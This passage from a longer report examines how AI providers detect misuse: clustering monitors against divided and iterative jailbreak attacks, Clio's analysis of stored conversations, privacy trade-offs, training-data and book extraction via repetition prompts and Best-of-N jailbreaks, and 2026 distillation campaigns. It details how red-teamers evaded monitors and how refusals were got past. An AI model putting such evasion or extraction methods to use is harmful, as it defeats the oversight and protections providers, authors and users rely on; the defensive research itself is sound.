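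3. It compares that embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster if the similarity reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. If enough evidence has built up, another language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

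The centre of a cluster is the mean of its members' embeddings. If a cluster has *n* members and its centre is *c*, a new member with embedding *e* moves the centre to (*nc* + *e*)/(*n* + 1). The system can therefore update the centre without looking up earlier embeddings.

Each cluster also has a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact copies. A request goes to the reviewing model if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. It also goes there if the cluster's *k* highest scores each exceed a minimum and their sum exceeds a threshold.

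In this invented example, *k* is 3, the scores must add up to more than 1.5, and each must be above 0.4. Four accounts send requests that join the same cluster.

| Account | Score of its request | Highest scores in the cluster | Sum | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.80 | No |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 | 1.25 | No |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.55 | Yes |

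An ordinary monitor that refused requests only above 0.8 would have allowed all four.

The reviewing model is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because the prompts mention software vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. The second instruction matters because a class of 200 students working on the same security exercise would produce matching evidence from 200 accounts.

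### Why clusters cost less than pairs

Suppose a service has stored a million earlier requests in 10,000 clusters. Matching a new request against every cluster takes 10,000 comparisons, while matching it against every earlier request takes a million. Regrouping all the requests by comparing every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons, and a live system would have to repeat this for each new request.

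Brown and colleagues express the cost of handling one request as roughly

cost = *S* + *dM* + *M* log *M* + *qC*

*S* is the compute used by the ordinary monitor, which does not depend on how much traffic the service has stored. *M* is the number of clusters and *d* is the length of an embedding, so *dM* is the compute needed to compare a new request with every cluster. Sorting the results adds *M* log *M*. *C* is the compute used by the reviewing model, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 otherwise. Comparing the new request with all *N* earlier requests would take *dN*, and regrouping all the requests would take *dN*².

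The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than requests. A service with very varied traffic would need more clusters, and the stored data grew in proportion to their number. The system limits this growth by merging two clusters when the same conversations keep matching both.

The reviewing model checks few requests, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of all requests. The remaining 1% can still affect many users, because an agent that sends 100 requests during a task will probably have at least one delayed. The comparison assumes that the provider already runs a language model on every request. A provider that uses only probes that need little compute would see a larger slowdown.

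### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues produced the attacks by having one AI model divide difficult hacking exercises among agents running GPT-5.2. Each agent worked in a separate conversation and was not given the overall aim. The harmless traffic came from public records of coding agents and web chats. GPT-4.1 mini served as both the ordinary monitor and the reviewing model, so the stateful system's advantage did not come from a stronger model.

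The researchers used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attacks | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
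| 100 times | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ranges and repeated rows come from different threshold settings. In the last comparison, which may be the most useful, the stateful monitor caught the same share of campaigns while disrupting fewer than half as many harmless conversations. Its advantage at a 1.47% false-positive rate is less certain, because the difference of 11 percentage points amounts to only five or six attacks out of 50.

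A campaign counts as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker has already received most of the answers. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured how many harmful steps the attacker completed first. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, detection time by this measure was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one. An attack stopped after 25 steps may still have done damage, but the stateful monitor often detected attacks before their most harmful stages.

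The false-positive rates would be hard to accept on a large service. One of the simulated streams contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% meant refusing about 400 of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. The experiment's policy was deliberately strict and treated hacking-competition exercises as misuse, so a provider with a narrower policy might have fewer false positives.

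### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user identities. Unlike an outside attacker, they could see the suspiciousness scores and the cluster the system had assigned each request to.

In the exercise, related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version considers a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

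Brown and colleagues built the monitor to detect divided tasks, but it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too. The red-teamers tended to reuse versions of the same jailbreak when they changed identities, so the reviewing model received several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions. Additional material from the same conversation also raised the flagging rate, but only for the first few thousand tokens.

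The final system also caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the reviewing model directly. But Brown and colleagues say it does not solve distributed misuse, because a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### The same design against iterative searches

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this design, a similarity detector, on iterative jailbreak searches. It ignores account details, so spreading a search over more accounts doesn't affect detection. A language model judges each cluster of prompts, and if it finds a cluster harmful, the system blocks that cluster and refuses every later prompt that joins it.

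The tests covered 35 harmful tasks and two search programs whose only feedback was whether the system blocked each prompt. The first, whose success rate fell from 77% to 0%, was a version of the boundary-point search from the previous section and had up to 250,000 attempts per task. The second, PAIR, whose success rate fell from 80% to 9%, uses a language model to revise the prompt and had 9,600 attempts.

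The system blocked the boundary-point search's clusters within a few prompts on every task. After that, the program received only blocks, so it could no longer rank its variants. Early detection therefore matters more here than against a campaign that only collects answers, because it removes the feedback the search uses to improve.

Even with no attack under way, the stateful system blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%. A permanent block on a cluster also affects people who later ask something innocent on the same subject. Mistaken blocks are therefore likely to be concentrated in particular topics, and a user who works on one of them could be refused repeatedly.

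Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the model that judges clusters could reduce the false alarms. A provider could also let blocks expire or, as in the design by Brown and colleagues, use the reviewing model to check the current request instead of blocking everything near it. Attackers who adapt to this kind of clustering can still defeat it.

### Analysing stored conversations later

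A provider that does not need an immediate answer can group a large set of stored conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in December 2024. A model first summarises features of each conversation, such as the user's task. The system embeds and groups the summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The system then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad group such as "writing assistance" and move down to more specific ones.

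In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic used Clio to find several networks of accounts on its live service. One network used many accounts to ask for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Accounts in another network all used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases because the wording or format varied.

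| | Live monitor | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | As each request arrives | After the conversations have taken place |
| What it compares | One request with existing clusters | A large sample of conversations with each other |
| Who acts on the result | A model refuses the request | Staff investigate and may ban accounts |
| What an attacker may gain first | The early steps of a campaign | Possibly everything |
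| Cost of a false alarm | An honest user's request fails | Staff may read an honest user's conversation |

At the time Tamkin and colleagues described Clio, a small group of authorised Anthropic staff reviewed each suspicious cluster, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on the clusters. This review makes it practical to investigate patterns too weak to justify refusing a request, such as many people asking for similar keywords.

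Later analysis can also improve the live checks. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each cluster of conversations with another model's rating of how concerning the cluster was. In clusters flagged far more often than the rating justified, the researchers found false alarms, including requests for help with résumés and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons*. A provider could use the same comparison to find subjects on which a live monitor refuses innocent users.

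Clio looks for patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single extreme case. Even when it finds a campaign, similar prompts may reveal only some of the accounts involved. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a content-based test that identified between 12% and 31% of the accounts in a campaign. Between 94% and 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Investigators could start from those accounts, but would need other links, such as shared payment details or network addresses, to find the rest.

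### The privacy cost

To compare conversations across accounts, a provider must keep some record of what people wrote. Embeddings are enough to form clusters, but Brown and colleagues' monitor also stores the text of suspicious conversations so that the reviewing model can read excerpts from several users in one prompt. If the alarm is false, the provider has kept and analysed an innocent user's text because it resembled another user's.

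Anthropic applies stronger privacy protections to Clio in research than in safety investigations. In research, the models leave personal details out of their summaries, the system discards clusters with too few accounts, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the resulting clusters. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Banning someone requires this traceability, but it makes users' privacy depend mainly on who has access.

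Researchers disagree even about how well the research protections work. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026, the company gave three outside research groups summaries of Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the summaries and could not.

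*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a local copy of the system. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data recovered the medical history in up to 65% of artificial target chats. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit should have assumed a stronger attacker, and that layers of informal protection cannot replace a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Their experiment concerns summaries that outsiders can read, so it does not show that anyone could obtain the results of Anthropic's internal safety investigations.

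Anthropic normally deletes retained conversations after 30 days but may keep flagged material for longer. It says its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group can do so in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. In November 2026, Anthropic applied its retention rules to Claude Fable 5.2, a generally available model, so they affect far more than a few specialist customers.

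The newer systems, in which customers hold their own data, change who sees an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards automatically analyses a rolling window of traffic, and customers can choose to have alerts go to their own staff with no review by Anthropic employees. This suits a bank with stolen credentials, because the bank wants to find the thief, but it would be less useful if the customer were responsible for the abuse. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI the category and severity of an alert without the text, so OpenAI can still act against the account.

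Storing each customer's data separately makes it harder to link accounts from different organisations. To detect a campaign across ten customers, a provider would need to combine information from ten stores without revealing one customer's prompts to another. This difficulty may matter less for networks of newly created accounts. OpenAI grants zero data retention only to approved customers, so new accounts would normally still produce the standard 30-day logs.

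Technical controls could let customers verify some of these promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, discusses encryption, protected computing environments and remote attestation, a way to prove which software a server is running. Appeals remain one of the difficulties, because a customer who believes an alert is wrong may have to show the provider the text that the system was designed to hide.

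### What simulated traffic can show

A simulation can compare two monitors fairly because both receive the same requests and the researchers know which ones are harmful. It can also reveal design faults and show how cost grows with traffic, but it is much less reliable for predicting how many honest customers a deployed monitor would disturb.

Public chat records differ from commercial traffic. Sabolić and colleagues drew their harmless prompts from several public collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Tamkin and colleagues found to contain more attempts to test a model's limits than Claude's traffic. Such prompts are probably more likely to trigger a safety system, so the 3.5% false-positive rate may overstate what an ordinary service would see. Anthropic had a similar problem when its research partners tested their questions on WildChat, another public collection. Some questions that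 had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

Tests on public conversation collections could understate how often a monitor mistakes innocent groups for a campaign. These collections contain few examples of the groups most likely to be mistaken for one, such as a company whose 500 employees use the same template or an app that adds the same instructions to every customer's prompt. Researchers also have to guess which conversations belong to the same person. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) used hashed IP addresses from WildChat in place of accounts, although several people can share an address and one person can use several, which is also a problem for rate limiters.

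Artificial attackers can be too easy to recognise. In the same study, a classifier for distinguishing prompts written by language models from real ones scored 0.97 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not use it to detect attacks, but a monitor tested on generated prompts might detect their style instead of their purpose. The researchers also built artificial accounts by drawing prompts from across a large pool, which made the accounts less focused on particular topics than real ones. When they built accounts this way from random real prompts, one test still ranked them as more suspicious than genuine accounts about 88% of the time, so it was partly detecting how the researchers had assembled the accounts.

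Clio's results have the opposite weakness. It found real networks in real traffic, but nobody knows how many it missed. Outsiders also cannot tell how closely current systems resemble the published designs. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* notes that providers mention tools for finding coordinated accounts without explaining how they work. A provider could learn much more by running a monitor on its own traffic without blocking anyone, then investigating a sample of both the flagged and unflagged groups. That would show how often honest customers behave like a coordinated campaign, which *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* lists among the most important measurements still missing.

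## Extracting training data through an API

An attacker who wants text that a model memorised in training may need anywhere from one request to millions. The number depends mainly on how strongly the model memorised that text, which a rate limiter cannot measure. Monitors that look for many related requests are therefore better at catching an attacker who collects any memorised text they can get than one who wants a particular passage.

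### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. Earlier extraction attacks had worked mostly on small academic models. The team generated many samples and selected 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned a surprisingly high probability compared with a second measure, such as the probability from another language model. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered text had appeared in only one training document.

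*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that training data could be extracted from the model behind ChatGPT, although chat models had at first looked much safer. In an initial sample of 50 million tokens from the model, only 0.02% belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from known web text. The researchers then found a repetitive prompt that made the model stop answering like a chatbot and produce text resembling its training data, which made it copy about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 responses they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

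They also tested whether ordinary prompts would have revealed the problem. They gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% correctly, while a related model without the conversational training completed 75%. That training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a provider that tests only with ordinary prompts can badly underestimate what its model could reveal.

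Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation but do not describe it. OpenAI's later models reveal less to API users. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), GPT-4 returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and lets users adjust how the model chooses among them, while GPT-5 does neither. The paper does not say that the ChatGPT attack prompted this change.

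### Thirteen books and four models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce whole books. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, using thirteen books, eleven of which were under copyright in the United States.

In the first phase of the experiment, the researchers gave the model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the response was close enough to the real text, they moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text from the book. They stopped when the model refused, reached an ending or returned an error, or when they had used up a fixed number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so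 the researchers used Best-of-N jailbreaking, with up to 10,000 prompt variants per book.

They measured success as the share of the book reproduced in near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, counting only passages that appeared in the right order. As a control, they included a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The first phase failed on this novel every time, as expected if the text extracted from the other books had been memorised.

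The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 |

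These shares come from the paper's main text. The word counts in its appendix give slightly lower shares, such as 92.3% for Claude. Some of the costs are also rough. For Grok 3, the appendix lists 24,474 output tokens but almost 57,000 recovered words, and these figures cannot both be right for the same run.

Most books yielded far less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Its run on *Beloved* took 600 requests and cost $189, but recovered only 2% of the book. Gemini runs usually cost less than a dollar and recovered less than 10% of the book. Ahmed and colleagues accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The results matter more as evidence in copyright disputes. In two American cases, judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works.

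The safeguards intervened at different points:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the first request until the jailbreak succeeded, and some early trial runs also ended in refusals later on.
- GPT-4.1 refused at the start and again during every run that got past it, usually at the end of the first chapter.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro's API sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about its guard against reciting copyrighted material.
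- Grok 3 refused only once, at the 24th request for more of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

GPT-4.1 produced more text when the researchers ran the procedure separately on each chapter, so the model had memorised text beyond the point where it refused to continue.

Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly warn against using these figures to rank the models. They tuned the settings for each model to recover more text, mostly report a single run per book, and used the jailbreak on only two models. A high figure shows that extraction was possible under those conditions, but a low one may only mean that this procedure worked badly. All four models are several generations old. At publication, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but Anthropic had already removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application.

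### How memorisation sets the number of attempts

Suppose that each response to a prompt contains a particular passage with probability *p*. Solving the repeated-trial formula from Best-of-N jailbreaking for the number of tries gives *n*, the attempts an attacker needs to see the passage at least once with confidence *c*:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 95%, *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so the attacker needs 2,995 attempts. For 95% confidence, 3/*p* is a good approximation when *p* is small.

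| Chance per attempt | Attempts for 95% confidence | Time at 50 requests per minute | Time at 4,000 requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 seconds | Under a second |
| 0.1 | 29 | 35 seconds | Under a second |
| 0.01 | 299 | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1 hour | 45 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 42 days | 12.5 hours |

Memorisation determines *p*, and a modest difference in memorisation can decide whether extraction is easy or infeasible. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a 99% chance, *p* is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and four attempts are enough. At 90% per token, *p* falls to 0.5% and the attacker needs 580 attempts. At 50% per token, the attacker needs more than three quadrillion.

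*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) states the formula's assumptions: the attacker always uses the same prompt, the attempts are independent, and *p* stays constant. These assumptions fail if the model always chooses the most likely token, because repeating the prompt then gives the same result every time. They also fail if the attacker changes the prompt, which can raise *p* suddenly, as the ChatGPT attack did. A provider that calculates *n* from ordinary prompts may therefore overestimate how many attempts an attacker needs.

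The formula also does not predict the number of requests in the book experiments. Ahmed and colleagues used the setting that favours the most likely token and asked for a new part of the book with each request. They needed hundreds of requests because books are long.

Cooper and colleagues also show how much memorised text attackers cannot practically extract. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, would generate each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a later novel by the same author, which the model could not have seen. This put the threshold at 10⁻²¹. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word. For a passage at the threshold, a 95% chance of extraction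 would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second is almost seven times the age of the universe.

### What the traffic might show

These experiments suggest four signs a provider could look for, but most are inferred from how the attacks work and have no measured detection rate.

| Sign | Why extraction may produce it | Evidence | Legitimate traffic that looks similar |
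|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests to continue | A book does not fit in one response | Present in the book experiments, which did not test a detector | Fiction writing, long reports |
| Very long total output | The attacker joins many responses together | As above | Translation, code generation |
| Many samples of one prompt | A passage with a low *p* needs many attempts | Follows from the formula; similarity detectors have results for jailbreak searches | Developers comparing a model's answers |
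| Output that matches known text | This is what the attacker wants | Researchers use it to measure extraction after the fact | Quotations, software licences |

The first two signs appear only when a provider looks at a whole conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the *Harry Potter* text in 480 pieces, none unusually long. The 480 requests contained 29 million input tokens and produced only 118,000 output tokens, probably because each one resent the text so far. An AI agent that resends its history can have a similarly high ratio of input to output, so the content of the new input matters more. At each step, an agent usually adds a tool's results and a novelist usually adds instructions about the plot, while somebody extracting a book adds almost nothing.

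A provider can easily find repeated copies of a prompt by matching exact hashes, even across accounts. It can also see the sampling settings where users can change them. Thousands of copies of one prompt, sent with settings that make the responses vary, suggest that somebody is trying to get a rare response. A developer measuring how consistent a model's answers are would send similar requests, though usually fewer of them.

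Repeated jailbreak attempts can also reveal an extraction campaign. The single-account detector described earlier raised an alarm at 20 similar prompts in an hour. It would usually have caught the attempts on GPT-4.1, because getting past the first phase took at least 24 attempts for nine of the ten books on which the jailbreak worked. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six attempts were enough for half of the twelve books, so the detector would have missed those. The extraction from Gemini and Grok used no jailbreak, so their traffic would not have shown this sign.

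Liu and colleagues propose detecting series of queries that look like probes, then slowing or blocking them. They did not test this, and they assume that the provider can tell who sent each query. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attempts to copy a model's abilities, where the signal builds up over many requests. Such a method has little signal to detect when an attacker obtains a memorised passage in five requests.

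### Where rate limits help

Rate limits work best against broad harvesting, in which the attacker takes any memorised text that appears. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and found about 590,000 different memorised sequences of 50 tokens. Generating 500 billion tokens yielded more than 30 million. An account limited to 400,000 output tokens per minute, as in Anthropic's Start tier, would need 42 hours to generate a billion tokens and 2.4 years to generate 500 billion.

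Price is an obstacle too. When Nasr and colleagues did their work, a billion output tokens from one of OpenAI's models would have cost $2,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, they would cost $50,000. Using more accounts would save the attacker time, but it would save money only if the accounts were stolen.

A limit does much less to protect a single passage that the model knows well. Turning the formula round gives the smallest *p* at which an attacker with *n* attempts will probably succeed:

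*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

With 1,000 attempts, an attacker has a 95% chance of extracting a passage that the model reproduces 0.3% of the time. Reducing the allowance to 100 attempts raises that threshold only to 3%. The stricter limit would slow many honest customers while protecting only passages with reproduction rates between 0.3% and 3%, and anything the model reproduces half the time would still appear within about five attempts. This is particularly serious for personal information, because a single response containing somebody's address is enough to do harm.

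Extracting even a whole book may fit within ordinary rate limits. The 480 requests for *Harry Potter* are 12% of what the Start tier allows in one minute. Their 29 million input tokens would use about 15 minutes of the tier's input-token allowance, or less if the provider does not count cached text. The model's speed would probably delay the attacker more than the rate limiter would. A provider could instead cap the number of continuations in a conversation, but this would also stop novelists and translators partway through their work.

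### Matching outputs against known text

Output matching checks responses for the memorised text itself, so it can work on the first request, regardless of who sent it. Nasr and colleagues compared model outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. They built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, which lets a program look up a sequence quickly. The index took up 45 terabytes, and they had to load it in 32 parts. The whole study's work took three weeks on one large machine, which is fine for research but far too slow for checking live responses.

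A provider could use a much smaller index that covers only the works it most wants to protect. For 100,000 books of 100,000 words each, storing an eight-byte hash of the passage starting at each word would take about 80 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server. The provider would hash the model's output in the same way during generation and stop the response after a long enough match. This would save little computation because the model would already have generated part of the passage.

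Longer matches are stronger evidence that a model memorised the text. Nasr and colleagues compared new news articles with older web text and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that to 50 to be safe. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to complete passages from Wikipedia. With 10-token endings, it reproduced 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of those written later, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so personal details need a separate check, such as a search for contact details followed by a lookup.

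Exact matching also misses passages with small differences. Before scoring the books, Ahmed and colleagues had to standardise quotation marks, dashes and capital letters, then join matching blocks separated by a few words. A live filter would need similar tolerance, as well as the right reference text. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 that contained memorised text, compared with 70 using their nine terabytes of reference text. A provider has an advantage because it can search its own training data.

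Many matches are harmless. The text recovered from ChatGPT included software licences, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. A customer may also paste in a chapter of a book and ask the model to correct the spelling, so the output will match the book. The filter should therefore ignore text that is already in the prompt, unless the model wrote it earlier in the conversation. If the filter ignored the model's earlier output too, it would miss much of a book that an attacker was extracting piece by piece.

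Gemini's recitation guard shows that a large provider can run this general kind of check on live traffic. The guard interrupted some attempts to extract books, but Ahmed and colleagues still recovered about three quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini. They did not measure how often the guard stops legitimate responses.

### Removing duplicates before training

Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers often remove duplicates. Carlini and colleagues recommended careful deduplication but warned that it could not prevent every attack. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data.

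The Pythia family of open models includes versions trained with and without deduplication. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each version and estimated how many different 50-token sequences an attacker could eventually extract.

| Model | Estimated extractable sequences | Share of output that was memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.37 million | 0.453% |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 4.15 million | 0.578% |
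| Pythia 6.9B | 6.76 million | 0.548% |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 6.76 million | 0.596% |

The estimated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one, while both deduplicated models produced memorised text more often. The researchers attribute the small improvement to coarse deduplication, which leaves repeated passages inside documents that differ overall, but they could not explain the higher rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that aggressive deduplication can make some of the remaining text easier to extract, because unusual passages often have only one likely continuation. Their evidence is correlations in a small model they trained on emails, so it supports caution about deduplication more than rejecting it.

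Liu and colleagues found that further training after the main run had a larger effect. They estimated how many queries an ideal attacker would need to extract passages from a collection of books. For the original Llama 3.1 8B, 20% of the passages could be extracted with 2³² queries (about 4.3 billion). After instruction training and a second stage that discouraged verbatim copying, the share was 0.4%. Like deduplication, this training protects against both single requests and a patient attacker with many accounts, but the provider has to change the model. For a model already in service, output matching is quicker because the provider can add a newly discovered passage to the index the same day.

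## The 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude and other models

When a laboratory copies a model's abilities, the provider has no known text to match against the responses, so it has to detect the campaign from the traffic. Anthropic has published more about doing this on a live service than any other provider. Its disclosures since February 2026 give the size of individual campaigns, the signals that linked the accounts, and an estimate of how well its defences have worked.

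### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which run networks of fraudulent accounts and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

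| Laboratory | Requests | What it wanted from Claude | What identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
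| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, dates in its product plans |

MiniMax sent about 87 times as many requests as DeepSeek. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most businesses would test a new model before moving that much work, so a sudden switch by many accounts at once may be a useful signal of distillation.

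### What one account sends

Sixteen million requests across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests per minute, so an account could send them all in ten seconds. Spread over a month, they come to 22 a day, which would be unremarkable for one office worker. A rate limit low enough to interfere with such an account would make the service useless to most developers.

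The number of requests per account varied widely between the campaigns. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 1,000, they averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 requests each, at least five times the overall average. Yet the Start tier allows even 17,000 requests in little more than four minutes.

The 24,000 accounts were also a small part of the abuse on the service, equal to less than 2% of the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025.

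### The signals that linked the accounts

| Signal | Example from the February disclosure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | Tens of thousands of variations on one data-analysis prompt | A template |
| Narrow focus | Heavy traffic aimed at a few abilities | A company that sells a coding tool |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in step | Jobs scheduled for the same hour |
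| Shared payment method | DeepSeek's accounts had some in common | Departments with one company card |
| Network addresses | Correlations between accounts | An office or a cloud server |
| Request metadata | Matches with named employees | An employee's own, unrelated use |

The first two signals, which come from the content of the prompts, show that somebody is probably collecting training material. Timing and payment details show that apparently separate accounts are connected. Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's identical traffic patterns as load balancing, in which an operator divides work among accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Network addresses and metadata were the most useful evidence for identifying the laboratory responsible.

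These signals are much stronger in combination. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign. Suppose also that a shared payment card is 50 times as common among campaign accounts as among honest ones, synchronised timing 20 times as common, and a repeated prompt structure 10 times as common. For an account with all three, the odds of belonging to a campaign are

(1 / 9,999) × 50 × 20 × 10 ≈ 1.

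The probability has risen from 0.01% to about 50%. With any one of the three signals, it would still be 0.5% or less.

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the signals are independent among honest accounts. Ten departments of one retailer may share a card, a nightly schedule and a template. An identity check can help because the departments can show who they are. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

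### From three laboratories to seven

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba sent over 151 million requests between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories. Moonshot sent over 23 million in the same months. DeepSeek sent over 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times as many as in the earlier disclosure.

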